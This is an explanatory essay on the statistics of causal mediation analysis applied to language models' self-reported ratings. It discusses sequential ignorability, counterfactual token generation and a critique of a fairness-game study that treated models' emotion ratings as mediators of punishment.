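# Can mediation analysis on a model's own verbal reports reveal its decision mechanisms?

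## Mediation analysis and models' verbal reports

Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Social scientists use it mostly on people, for instance to test whether a training course improves performance by raising confidence. Some researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using the model's statements about itself as the third variable.

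Suppose a model playing a game about fairness learns that one player has kept 20 of 30 points and left a partner with 10. The model rates how angry this makes it, then decides whether to give up points of its own to punish the first player. Suppose also that greedier splits bring angrier ratings, and that punishment is more common after angrier ratings. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game of this kind, with ratings of how pleasant and how intense the feeling was, and concluded from a mediation analysis, roughly, that anger drove the punishment. But the only evidence of anger in such an analysis is a number that the model typed. That number may itself have made the model more likely to punish, it may reflect something inside the model that did so, or it may have had no part in the decision.

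### The product of coefficients

The analysis needs three variables. The treatment is what the experimenter changes, here the split. The outcome is the decision to punish or accept. The mediator is the intermediate variable that supposedly carries the effect, here the rating. The indirect effect is the part of the split's effect on the decision that passes through the rating. The direct effect is the part that passes through any other route, including routes nobody has thought of.

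The psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny gave the method its best-known form in 1986, as a short series of regressions. With X for the treatment, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome, the two that matter most are:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

The i terms are constants and the e terms are errors. The textbook chapter *Mediation and Moderation* defines a as the effect of the treatment on the mediator, b as the partial effect of the mediator controlling for the treatment, and c′ as the partial effect of the treatment controlling for the mediator. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = constant + (c′ + ab)X + error, so the total effect of the treatment, c, is c′ + ab. The indirect effect is the product ab, hence the name "product of coefficients".

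Suppose a model screens payments, and a random half of its prompts carry a warning about the recipient. The model rates the risk from 0 to 10 and then approves or refuses the payment. Without the warning, its average rating is 4 and it approves 80% of payments. With the warning, its average rating is 6 and it approves 50%. So a is 2 and the total effect is −0.30. Among payments with the same warning status, the approval rate is 0.10 lower for each extra point of rated risk, so b is −0.10. The indirect effect is 2 × −0.10 = −0.20, which leaves a direct effect of −0.10. A paper would report that rated risk mediated 67% of the warning's effect (0.20/0.30).

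That wording follows standard teaching, such as the university handout *Testing Mediation with Regression Analysis*, which describes the indirect effect as the portion of the relationship that the mediator carries. But the estimates behind the 67% don't all support a causal reading equally well. Both a and c come from a randomised comparison, because the experimenter decided which prompts got the warning. The ratings were not assigned, so b comes from comparing payments that the model happened to rate as riskier with payments it happened to rate as safer. Reading b as an effect requires a further assumption called sequential ignorability, which is roughly that the ratings are as good as random given what the analysis has controlled for.

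The percentage can also exceed 100%. If the direct effect were +0.10 and the indirect effect −0.20, the total would be −0.10 and the rating would "mediate" 200% of it. Also, approval is a yes-or-no outcome, which is usually analyzed with logistic regression, where c no longer equals c′ + ab exactly.

### How a written rating reaches the decision

We know the overall procedure a language model follows, whereas the steps between an offence and a punishment are mostly hidden in a person. A model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that for Claude average about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. To produce one token, the network makes a single pass over the text in its context window, which Anthropic likens to a working memory. The pass computes activations, which are lists of numbers at every token position and layer, and ends with a probability for each possible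 next token. A sampling step then picks one at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The model adds the new token to the text and makes its next pass over the longer version.

Once the model has written "8" for risk, the 8 is part of the input to everything it generates afterward, including the decision. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical analysis of what written reasoning adds to a model, treats generated tokens as the links that carry information from one forward pass to the next.

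Information about the warning can reach the decision through the written 8 or bypass it. When the network computes the decision, it also draws on activations at earlier positions, including those where it processed the warning. If any of those activations represent perceived risk, they may do so whether or not anyone asks for a rating.

Sampling complicates the interpretation of b. Suppose the rating is the first thing the model writes. If the experimenter runs the same prompt twice, the activations up to that point are the same, apart from small numerical differences. If the model writes 6 on one run and 8 on the other, the difference comes from the random draw. Comparing many such reruns gives good evidence about how the written number affects the decision, but none about the state that came before the number, because that state doesn't vary. Across different prompts, the state and the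 number vary together, so a regression on the pooled data mixes variation from sampling with variation between prompts.

### When and where the model reports

A verbal report is anything a model says about its own states or reasons, such as a rating, a stated confidence, an explanation or a chain of thought. A report can affect only what the model generates after it.

Mediation analysis requires the report to come before the decision, as in the fairness game, because a mediator must precede the outcome. But asking for a report may change what happens next, a problem survey researchers call measurement reactivity. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models of modest size rate states such as wellbeing and interest from 0 to 9, and tracked the same states with probes, simple classifiers that read a variable from activations. Where rating and probe were significantly related,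 probe readings taken before the question explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and readings taken just after it explained 13.6%. The question itself shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by as much. Such a rating mostly describes the model's state after the question, while an experimenter studying the effect of the unfair split needs to know its state before the question.

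Reasoning models pose a further problem because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. If one prompt asks for both a rating and a decision, the model can settle the decision in its chain of thought before it gives the rating, even though the rating comes first in the answer.

A report made after a decision cannot have caused that decision, although it can affect the next one if it stays in the context window. Liu and colleagues also collected a second rating after each choice, and three of their four models reported feeling better after punishing than after accepting. This difference is an effect of the choice, or of how stories about punishing cheats usually go. A model that reports afterwards can also read its own output and construct an explanation from it, as an outsider would. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan,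 2025) argues that a model's description of the process behind its own creative writing is not valid introspection, but accepts a model correctly inferring its own temperature setting as a minimal case of introspection.

Researchers can also collect the report and the decision in separate sessions, so that neither appears in the other's context. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' descriptions of their personality with their choices, does this to keep the descriptions from priming the choices. In a side test with both in one conversation, the gap between description and choice shrank for six of seven models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.505 to 0.343.

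Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, made the same comparison across 11 models and four tasks. On a test of sycophancy, where a model can go along with other people's answers, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was 0.47 within one conversation and −0.07 across two conversations. On an honesty task, about how models state and revise their confidence, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. For sycophancy, stated intentions were fairly stable between the two kinds of session (a correlation of 0.59), but behaviour was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the report had been shaping the behaviour, which they call within-session context priming, as opposed to common-cause coupling, where a stable feature of the model shapes both. The inference is reasonable but a little hasty, because splitting the session removes the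 questionnaire along with the answers, and the questions alone might do the priming.

A chain of thought is harder to classify because it both reports reasons and helps produce the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* argues that some problems are impossible for a transformer, the standard design for language models, to solve in a single pass but become solvable when the model can write intermediate tokens. The argument does not require those tokens to be readable, or to be faithful, that is, to match the factors that produced the answer. A model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still give a false account of why it chose that answer. The text also may not remain available to the model. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a set-up in which the interface removes a model's earlier thinking from the conversation before later turns, so a mood mentioned only there would be gone by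 the time of a later decision.

### Three readings of the same result

Go back to the model that rated a payment's risk at 8 and refused it.

On the first reading, the written 8 itself changed the decision. After writing a high number, the model made a decision consistent with it. This could happen even if the 8 didn't accurately describe anything inside the model. If the experimenter replaces the 8 with a 2 before the model decides, approvals should rise.

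In the report-as-measurement reading, the rating tracks an internal state, and that state changed the decision. This is what most people mean when they say that anger or suspicion "drove" a choice. If this reading is correct, swapping the digit should have little effect on the decision. Raising the state should produce more refusals, even in runs where nobody asks for a rating, and higher ratings in runs where somebody does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out two conditions that bear on the link from state to report. Grounding requires that a different state would have led to a different description. Internality requires that this influence not run through text the model has already written, since otherwise the model could be inferring its state from its own words.

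Accuracy alone does not establish grounding, because a model may have learned true statements about itself the way it learned everything else. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose on behalf of fictitious characters with hidden preferences, such as how much one of them minds noise in a washing machine. In a separate context window, they asked the model to state the weights behind its choices. Early in training, the choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but the stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the model's own choices. Later, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, without any training on the reports. They then built 32 pairs of models from the two stages and scored how much each trained component mattered for choosing and for reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores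 was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues take a shared nearby cause of this kind as evidence of grounding. In this design the report cannot have caused the choice, so the case for treating the report as a measurement of what drove the choice rests on both drawing on the same stored preference.

The remaining possibility is that the report is a by-product. The rating reflects the warning, or a decision that is already forming, and neither the rating nor the state it names affects the outcome. Marks and Vollberg (2026) report results that fit this account in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked models how it would feel to win or lose various sums. The models reported strong feelings about even small amounts when each sum came in its own prompt, but their ratings rose almost in proportion to the money when they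 rated many sums side by side. In a separate task, the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, and their feeling ratings did not reliably explain those choices better than the money at stake did. These results count against the view that the rating measures a state that influences the decision, but they don't rule it out, because a poor rating of such a state would produce much the same results.

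| Reading | Edit the written rating, leave the earlier state alone | Change the internal state, hold the written rating fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Report as cause | Decision changes | Decision stays the same |
| Report as measurement | Decision stays the same | Decision changes |
| Report as by-product | Decision stays the same | Decision stays the same |

The regressions cannot distinguish between the rows. Suppose the warning makes the model lean against the payment, this leaning determines its decision, and the model, when asked about risk, gives a rating that fits the leaning. Removing the rating would not change any decision, but the analysis could still return a = 2, b = −0.10 and 67% mediated.

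Both readings can be true at once, with the written number and an internal state each carrying part of the effect, and neither experiment in the table is as clean as its column heading suggests. If the 8 a model typed is replaced with a 2, the model computes new activations from the 2. If approvals then rise, the written number mattered, but it may have worked by creating an internal state that represents lower risk. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a 2025 post by Morris and Plunkett, describes a problem with changing the state instead. Such an intervention can produce an accurate report by a route that does not run through the state. Pushing the activations towards "high risk" might make the model more likely to type high numbers and words like "refuse". The ratings and the decisions would then move together, as report as measurement predicts, without the model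 having judged the payment to be any riskier.

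## What must hold for an indirect effect to be causal

We can compute a product of coefficients from three columns of numbers, whatever process produced them. To judge whether the 67% in the payment example is right, we need a definition of an indirect effect that doesn't depend on regression.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

Statisticians define these effects with potential outcomes, the values a variable would take under each possible treatment. Consider a single payment, and let X be 1 if the prompt carries the warning and 0 if it doesn't. The model would write one rating with the warning, M(1), and perhaps another without it, M(0). The decision may depend on both the warning and the rating, so Y(x, m) stands for the decision the model would make with warning status x and rating m. Building on work by James Robins and Sander Greenland (1992) and Judea Pearl (2001), Imai, Keele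 and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, define the two effects for each case as:

Indirect effect: δ(x) = Y(x, M(1)) − Y(x, M(0))

Direct effect: ζ(x) = Y(1, M(x)) − Y(0, M(x))

δ(1) is the effect of changing the rating from the one the model would have written without the warning to the one it writes with it, while the warning stays in the prompt. ζ(0) is the effect of adding the warning while the rating stays at its unwarned value. The two sum to the total effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), as do δ(0) and ζ(1).

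Pearl called these effects "natural" because each case keeps the mediator value it would have had anyway. A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value for every case, for example Y(1, 5) − Y(0, 5). An experimenter who types a 5 into every transcript measures the warning's effect at a rating of 5, which may differ from the part of the warning's effect that does not pass through the rating.

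The problem is the term Y(1, M(0)), the decision the model would make with the warning if its rating were the one it would have given without the warning. In an ordinary experiment each case also lacks one outcome, since no case is both treated and untreated, but randomisation lets us estimate the average missing outcome from the other group. No group supplies Y(1, M(0)), because every warned case comes with the rating given under the warning.

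### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues show that the data still determine the average of the crossed term under an assumption called sequential ignorability. With C for everything the researcher measured before the treatment, and ⊥ for "is statistically independent of", it has two parts:

{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X, given C

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x), given X = x and C

The first condition is that the treatment is as good as random among cases with the same C. The second is that the mediator is as good as random among cases with the same treatment and the same C. The ratings of warned and unwarned payments must also overlap. If the warning always moved the rating from below 4 to above 7, no warned payment could be compared with an unwarned one that had the same rating.

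When all this holds, we can estimate the crossed term by reweighting. Suppose the model rates risk only as low or high. With the warning, it rates 40% of payments low and approves 80% of the low ones and 30% of the high ones, or 50% overall. Without the warning, it rates 80% low. Applying the warned approval rates to the unwarned mix of ratings gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If the model approves 80% of payments without the warning, the indirect effect is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 and the direct effect is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, the same figures the regressions gave earlier. Unlike reweighting, the product of coefficients requires straight-line relationships and requires an extra point of rated risk to have the same effect on approval with and without the warning.

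But the calculation treats the 80% and 30% approval rates as effects of low and high ratings, although nobody assigned the ratings. If the model rated some warned payments low, those payments, or how the model processed them, probably differed from the rest, and that difference may also have affected the decision.

Controlling for the amount or the recipient's country can remove some of this confounding, but not all of it, because C may contain only variables that precede the treatment, and a state that the warning arouses comes later. Imai and colleagues point out that even when researchers observe such a confounder, they can't adjust for it without a further assumption. Adding the state to the regression works if every effect is linear and the same in all cases. Otherwise, even a perfect probe of the state would not be enough to determine the indirect effect through the rating.

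Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, derived the tightest possible bounds on the average indirect effect when only the treatment is randomised and the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables. The bounds always include zero, so the usual experiment cannot establish even the sign of the effect. One of their examples is a 2008 study by Brader and colleagues, in which people read a news story about immigration, answered questions about their anxiety and then said whether immigration should increase or decrease. A negative story with a picture of a Latino man produced the most anxiety and the most opposition, and the original analysis estimated how much of the effect on opposition occurred through anxiety. The fairness game has the same design, with models instead of people as participants.

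### Three mechanisms behind the same data

The error can be large. Suppose an experimenter randomises X, which shifts a hidden state H, say anger. The model writes a report R of that state and makes a decision Y, which could be the number of points it gives up to punish somebody:

H = X + e

R = H + u

Y = H + v

The errors e, u and v are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The experimenter sees X, R and Y but not H.

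Substituting for H gives R = X + e + u, so a = 1, and Y = X + e + v, so the total effect is also 1. We find b by comparing runs with the same X. Among those runs, R has variance 2, from e + u, and its covariance with Y is 1, because they share only e, which has variance 1. So b = 1/2 = 0.5, the indirect effect is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the direct effect is the remaining 0.5. A researcher would say that reported anger mediated 50% of the effect.

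The report mediated none of X's effect on Y. R doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so the experimenter could replace every report with a random number without changing any decision. The 50% figure is also wrong for anger, since all of X's effect passes through H. A regression with H in place of R would give b = 1 and a direct effect of zero.

The spurious direct effect comes from holding R fixed. Among runs with a report of exactly 3, e + u must be 3 in the untreated runs (X = 0) and 2 in the treated runs (X = 1). On average half of each sum is e, so e averages 1.5 in the untreated runs and 1 in the treated ones. The treated runs get 1 extra point of anger from X but have 0.5 less from e, so their punishments are only 0.5 higher on average.

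The second and third rows of the table describe different mechanisms that would produce the same data. In the second, the written report actually carries half the effect. In the third, a decision D forms in the activations before the model writes anything, and the report is a mixture of D and the treatment. In both rows, for a given X, the report and the decision each have mean X and variance 2, and their covariance is 1. With normal errors, those numbers determine the joint distribution.

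| Mechanism | Equations | Share "mediated" by R | Change in Y if the experimenter adds 1 to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state drives both | H = X + e; R = H + u; Y = H + v | 50% | 0 |
| Report causes half the effect | R = X + r; Y = 0.5X + 0.5R + w | 50% | +0.5 |
| Report echoes a formed decision | D = X + d; R = 0.5X + 0.5D + w; Y = D | 50% | 0 |

Here r and d have variance 2 and w has variance 1.5. With a million more trials, we could estimate the shared distribution more precisely, but we still couldn't tell the rows apart. The first row is also ambiguous, because the algebra doesn't depend on H being anger. If we call H "a leaning towards punishment" instead, every equation still holds, and the report becomes a by-product in the sense that anger had nothing to do with the decision.

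Researchers sometimes choose between such accounts by reversing an arrow and seeing which version gives the larger indirect effect. In this example, that means treating the decision as the mediator and the report as the outcome. The effect of X on Y is 1 and the coefficient of R on Y with X held fixed is 0.5, so the decision "mediates" 50% of the effect on the report. Even when the two figures differ, the larger one is not evidence that the arrows behind it are right, because each estimate already assumes its arrows.

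Comparing model fit fails for a related reason. A model with arrows from X to R, from X to Y and from R to Y has three coefficients for three associations, so it reproduces them perfectly whatever they are. So does the model with the last arrow reversed, from Y to R. The two models therefore get the same perfect fit score, even if both are wrong.

Timing helps a little, because the written decision comes after the written report and so can't have caused it. But D comes before both, and putting the report first in the transcript doesn't prevent that. Measuring H directly would help, since the first row implies that R and Y are unrelated once H and X are held fixed.

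### Noise in the report

If the state is the real mediator, the report measures it with error u, which lowers the estimate. In the first mechanism, b equals Var(e) / (Var(e) + Var(u)), which is the reliability of the report within each treatment group. If Var(u) were 3 instead of 1, the paper would report 25% mediated. Averaging four reports with independent errors would reduce Var(u) from 1 to 0.25 and raise the figure to 80%. The model's mechanism is the same in every case, so the "percentage mediated" here measures how noisy the reports are.

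Error can also push the estimate up. Suppose that on some runs the model writes in a more dramatic register, which adds the same amount s, with variance 1, to both the rating and the punishment. Then b becomes 2/3, though anger's effect on the punishment is unchanged. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists measurement error, non-linear relationships and omitted mediators that correlate with the measured one among the causes of spurious mediation. Omitted mediators are a particular worry with language models. An insult in a prompt might shift anger, suspicion, formality and the expected plot of the story together, and a single anger rating would partly reflect each of them.

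### Sensitivity analysis

No test on the observed data can show whether the second part of sequential ignorability holds. Imai and colleagues therefore recommend asking how badly it would have to fail to overturn the result. Their measure is ρ, the correlation between the error in the equation for the mediator and the error in the equation for the outcome. Sequential ignorability implies ρ = 0. An unmeasured cause that pushes the report and the decision in the same direction makes ρ positive. For each assumed value of ρ the indirect effect is:

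δ = a (σ_Y / σ_M) [ρ̃ − ρ √((1 − ρ̃²) / (1 − ρ²))]

where σ_Y and σ_M are the standard deviations of outcome and mediator left over after accounting for the treatment, and ρ̃ is the correlation between those leftovers. The researcher can estimate everything except ρ. The indirect effect is zero when ρ = ρ̃.

In the three-mechanism example, a is 1, the two standard deviations are equal and ρ̃ is 0.5. Assuming ρ = 0 gives the usual indirect effect of 0.5. At ρ = 0.25 it is about 0.28, at ρ = 0.5 it is zero, and at ρ = −0.5 it is 1, equal to the total effect.

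There is no agreed value of ρ at which a result counts as robust, so researchers compare studies. Imai and colleagues reanalysed JOBS II, a field experiment with 1,801 unemployed workers, some of whom attended workshops on job-search skills. The workshops were hypothesised to reduce depression by raising people's confidence in their ability to look for work. The estimated indirect effect was −0.016 on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to −0.002, and it reached zero at a ρ of −0.165 or −0.245, depending on the treatment condition. In another study they cite, the effect reached zero at 0.48. This comparison makes the example above look more robust than either study, because its estimated effect reaches zero only at 0.5, even if the hidden state drives both report and decision. In that case, the true ρ is exactly 0.5 and the report has no effect.

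If a rating tracks a state that drives the decision, the state is a common cause of the rating and the decision, so sequential ignorability fails for the rating. The more accurate the rating, the larger the violation. Sensitivity analysis is still worth doing, because a result that disappears at ρ = 0.1 is hardly worth defending. But a result that survives up to a high ρ is only weakly reassuring when the researcher's own hypothesis predicts a high ρ.

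### Whether to use the method at all

Some methodologists think researchers should stop running these regressions. Bullock, Green and Ha, in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), argued that mediation analyses of non-experimental data are likely to be biased, and that experiments on the mediator face other threats, which psychologists had mostly overlooked. They concluded that learning about mediators requires a programme of experiments designed for the purpose. In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, Bullock and Green complained that statisticians had criticised the standard method for decades, yet nearly every issue of the leading journals in social and personality psychology still used it. Keele (2014) presented the advice of two critics, Donald Green and Alan Gerber, on a lecture slide as "Don't do it!", alongside the objection that the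 counterfactuals in mediation are metaphysical.

Varying the mediator in a separate experiment isn't enough to identify the indirect effect either. Suppose an unfair split raises the anger rating by one point on average, and another experiment shows that each extra point written into the rating raises punishment by one unit on average. The indirect effect can still be negative. On half the prompts, the split might raise the rating by 3 while each point lowers punishment by 1. On the other half, it might lower the rating by 1 while each point raises punishment by 3. Both averages are +1, but the indirect effect is −3 on every prompt. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, who are among the defenders, raise this problem themselves.

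The defenders answer that researchers make causal claims about mechanisms whether or not they have a method for it, so it is better to state the assumption openly and measure how much the conclusions depend on it. They also say the assumption is a familiar one, since anyone who estimates a causal effect from observational data has to assume that no unmeasured cause distorts the comparison. The alternatives require assumptions too. Using the treatment as an instrumental variable, for example, allows unmeasured common causes of mediator and outcome but requires the direct effect to be zero. With a language model, that would mean the warning affects the decision only through the written rating, even though the warning is still in the context when the model decides.

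The critics seem to have the stronger argument in studies of people where the mediator is a feeling that nobody can assign. The situation is different for text in a model's context window, because an experimenter can assign it.

### Running the crossed condition

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose a crossover design for experiments on people. Each participant first goes through one condition while the researcher records the mediator and the outcome, then goes through the other condition with the mediator held at its first value. This yields the missing term Y(1, M(0)), provided that the first round does not affect the second and that an imposed mediator value has the same effect as one that arose by itself. But people remember the first round, and there is no obvious way to hold a mediator such as anxiety at the level recorded in that round.

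The procedure is simple with a language model. The experimenter runs the unwarned prompt and saves the rating, then runs the warned prompt with the saved rating inserted where the model would have written its own, and lets the model continue to the decision. Using a fresh context window for the second run prevents any carry-over from the first. If the inserted tokens are in the model's own turn and the text before them is the same, the model computes the same next-token probabilities as if it had generated those tokens itself, apart from small numerical differences.

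If the crossed runs in the payment example end in approval 70% of the time, the indirect effect of the written rating is 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20, and this estimate doesn't require assuming sequential ignorability. If they end in approval 50% of the time, the written rating has no average effect in warned prompts, and the regression's 67% came from a shared cause.

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the same definitions for generative models. It treats the output as a function of an intermediate quantity and of everything else the model computes from the input. One computes the natural effects by running that function with the intermediate quantity from one input and everything else from another.

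Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, ran a similar analysis on fictional people. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, generate census records that listed sex early, then items such as marital status and occupation, then income. To obtain the total effect of sex on income, they changed the person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record. To obtain the direct effect, they changed sex but kept all the other items before income fixed, and regenerated from income onward. In both comparisons, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and the total effect varied more than the direct effect. The men and women in the original records had identical median incomes, so comparing the medians would have missed the effect.

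Some commercial interfaces don't let users write part of the model's turn, and a rating quoted in a user's message may not have the same effect as one in the model's own turn. The model may almost never write a rating of 2 directly after an alarming warning, and if so, part of the measured effect is its response to an odd transcript. With a reasoning model, the experimenter has to decide whether the mediator is the rating alone or the rating together with the chain of thought before it. Both experimental conditions include the question about risk, so comparing them can't show the effect of asking it.

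If the model writes its rating first, sequential ignorability holds for the written number across reruns of one fixed prompt, even without pasting, because only the sampler varies the rating. It fails in the three-mechanism example because that example pools prompts that differ in e.

### Shared random draws

We can estimate average effects just by rerunning the model enough times, but it is harder to tell what would have happened in one particular run. Suppose the warned model refused a payment, and we want to know whether it would have approved that payment if the rating had been the unwarned one. A new run uses new random draws, so a different answer might be due to the draws rather than the rating.

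Chatzi and colleagues solve this by making the sampler's randomness explicit. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a random number U from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and then picks the token with the largest value of log(probability) + U. This chooses each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The experimenter can then change the earlier text, let the model compute new probabilities and reuse the old values of U. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token, because reusing only the seed would misalign the draws if the edited input had a different number of tokens.

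Reusing the random draws gives counterfactual stability, which means the chosen token can change only if the edit makes another token more likely relative to it. For example, if the model picked "approve" at odds of 0.6 to 0.4 and the edit makes the odds 0.7 to 0.3, it picks "approve" again. In tests on 2,000 prompts with two small open models, text regenerated with the old draws stayed closer to the original than text regenerated with new ones.

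The method also extends to agents. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) replayed a model that configured a simulated mobile network, changing the operator's instruction but keeping the model's random draws. They knew these draws exactly, but they had to infer the network's randomness from what happened in the original run. Their replays predicted the network's throughput under the changed instruction with a mean absolute error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running everything again.

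However, the outcome of a single run depends partly on the choice of sampler. Suppose that for one payment the warned model approves with probability 0.5 given its own rating and 0.7 given the unwarned rating. The probability of approval rises by 0.20 whether the two decisions use shared Gumbel draws or independent draws. With shared Gumbel draws, 40% of the refusals turn into approvals and no approvals turn into refusals. With independent draws, 70% of the refusals turn into approvals and 30% of the approvals turn into refusals. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the general point that two causal models can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. They defend the Gumbel version on the grounds that it is simple and has precedent in research on human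 choice.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that these token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that the model originally produced. For a yes-or-no decision, Gumbel draws give the smallest number of changed decisions that the two probabilities allow. A claim that the rating was decisive in 40% of refusals therefore depends on the choice of sampler as well as on the model, while the average effect of −0.20 doesn't depend on that choice.

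### Effects of text and effects of a state

Suppose anger drives punishment, as in the first row of the table, and the experimenter pastes reports across conditions. The pasted report replaces R, but H still comes from the prompt the model is reading, so the decision doesn't change and the indirect effect through R is correctly zero. The third row also gives zero, so the result leaves open whether the cause was anger, a decision that had already formed, or something nobody asked about. Shared random draws don't help, because they hold the sampler fixed and H is not part of the sampler.

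To measure the effect that runs through the state, the experimenter would need Y(1, H(0)), the decision of a model that has read the unfair split but is only as angry as it would have been after a fair one. Pasting in text cannot produce that. Dobriban's definitions allow the intermediate quantity to be a set of activations, and a researcher can copy activations from one run into another if the model is open. But the researcher must first establish which activations represent the anger. Copying too few would miss some of it, while copying all of them would transfer everything the model computed about the split, making the result 100% mediated whether or not anger affected the decision.

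## Studies that treat a model's ratings as mediators

In *Outraged AI*, the fairness-game study, Liu and colleagues compared 1,159 people with 4,068 agents, each a language model with a persona prompt. For each of the 1,017 people in their main study, they wrote a prompt giving that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological measures, such as sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity and depression. They gave every prompt to four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

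Each person and each agent watched a first player split 30 points, keeping between 15 and 20. The observer could cut that player's earnings to zero at a cost of 0 to 9 of its own 10 points. Before choosing, the observer rated its valence (how positive or negative it felt) and its arousal (how intense the feeling was), each from −100 to 100. The 60 rounds covered every combination of the six splits and ten costs once.

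The mediation analysis used the 50 rounds with an unfair split. The treatment was the number of points left for the second player, the mediator was the valence rating, and the outcome was whether the observer punished.

| Group | Indirect effect, low cost | Indirect effect, average cost | Indirect effect, high cost | Direct effect, average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.036 | −0.028 | −0.020 | −0.118 |
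| o3-mini | −0.039 | −0.078 | −0.117 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.006 | −0.018 | −0.029 | −0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.019 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.005 | −0.003 | −0.001 | −0.046 |

Each effect is the change in the probability of punishing when the split becomes fairer by one standard deviation, about 1.4 points. The −0.078 for o3-mini means that this increase in fairness lowered the probability of punishing by an estimated 7.8 percentage points through the rating. The direct effects for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are close to zero, so the regression attributes nearly all of the split's effect on these two models to the rating. The share attributed to the rating is about 19% for people and 6% for GPT-3.5.

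Some of the differences between rows come from how often each group punished. People punished 40% of unfair splits, while DeepSeek-V3 punished about 98%, which leaves very little variation in its decisions for a rating or any other variable to explain.

The same problem affects the result for cost. As punishment became more expensive, the indirect effect shrank in people but grew in the two reasoning models. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that emotion influenced the reasoning models more when the trade-off was hard. The growth could instead come from their regression, which models the probability of punishing as a straight line. If a worse rating multiplies the odds of punishing by the same factor at every cost, it changes the probability most when the choice is close to even and least when punishment is nearly certain.

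According to the fitted coefficients, o3-mini punished an average unfair split about 93% of the time at low cost and 71% at high cost. DeepSeek-R1 went from 97% to 88%. Higher costs moved both models closer to 50%, while people moved further from it, from 56% to 24%. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose, from 89% to 95%, and its indirect effect shrank. DeepSeek-V3 stayed near 98%, and its indirect effect barely changed. The pattern in all five groups is roughly what we would expect if the rating's relationship with the odds of punishing didn't depend on cost, though a logistic regression would test this better.

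### One line of output

The model wrote its valence, its arousal, a 1 or 0 for the choice, and then its valence and arousal after the choice, all on one line. The first valence number was therefore in the model's context when it chose, so the report itself could have caused the choice. But nobody changed that number to see whether the choice would change with it.

The models also had more information than people did when giving the rating. People rated the split before they learned the cost of punishing. The models' prompt gave the split and the cost together, and the instruction to choose came before the question about feelings. That question was only about how the model felt on seeing the split, yet the cost affected the answers. For each standard deviation of extra cost, DeepSeek-V3's valence fell by 0.225 standard deviations, GPT-3.5's by 0.124 and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.095, while o3-mini's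 rose by 0.028 and people's hardly changed. So for at least three of the models, the mediator was partly a reaction to the decision they were about to make.

The two reasoning models could also have settled the decision in their chain of thought before writing any of the line. They have the largest indirect effects at average cost, so the evidence for mediation is strongest in the models where we have the least reason to think the rating came before the decision.

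The prompt's example answer may also have influenced the model's ratings. It showed a valence of −33, a decision to punish, and then a valence of +24. This matches the researchers' hypothesis that observers feel bad about unfairness, punish it, and then feel better. When DeepSeek-V3 punished, its average valence was −23 before the choice and +14 after it. We can't tell from the published comparisons whether it would have produced similar numbers without the example.

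### Asking for the rating

A correlation between ratings and choices doesn't show that emotion causes punishment, so Liu and colleagues ran a second study. In Study 2a, the same agents played the same 60 rounds without being asked how they felt. Asking for emotion ratings roughly doubled the odds of punishing for people and for o3-mini, and multiplied the odds by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1, 11 for DeepSeek-V3 and 170 for GPT-3.5. These figures are converted from the reported coefficients.

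They describe this as the first causal evidence that language models use emotion to guide moral decisions. They argue that the split arouses an emotion-like state and that reporting the state makes it explicit, which strengthens its influence on the choice. They cite evidence that expressing anger has this effect on people.

The rival explanation is measurement reactivity. A question about feelings suggests that feelings are relevant to the choice. The answer also puts a negative number into the context, and in most stories, characters who have just said how outraged they are act on it. A model that has learned this pattern from its training text would punish more when asked about its feelings, even if the unfair split had caused nothing like anger beforehand.

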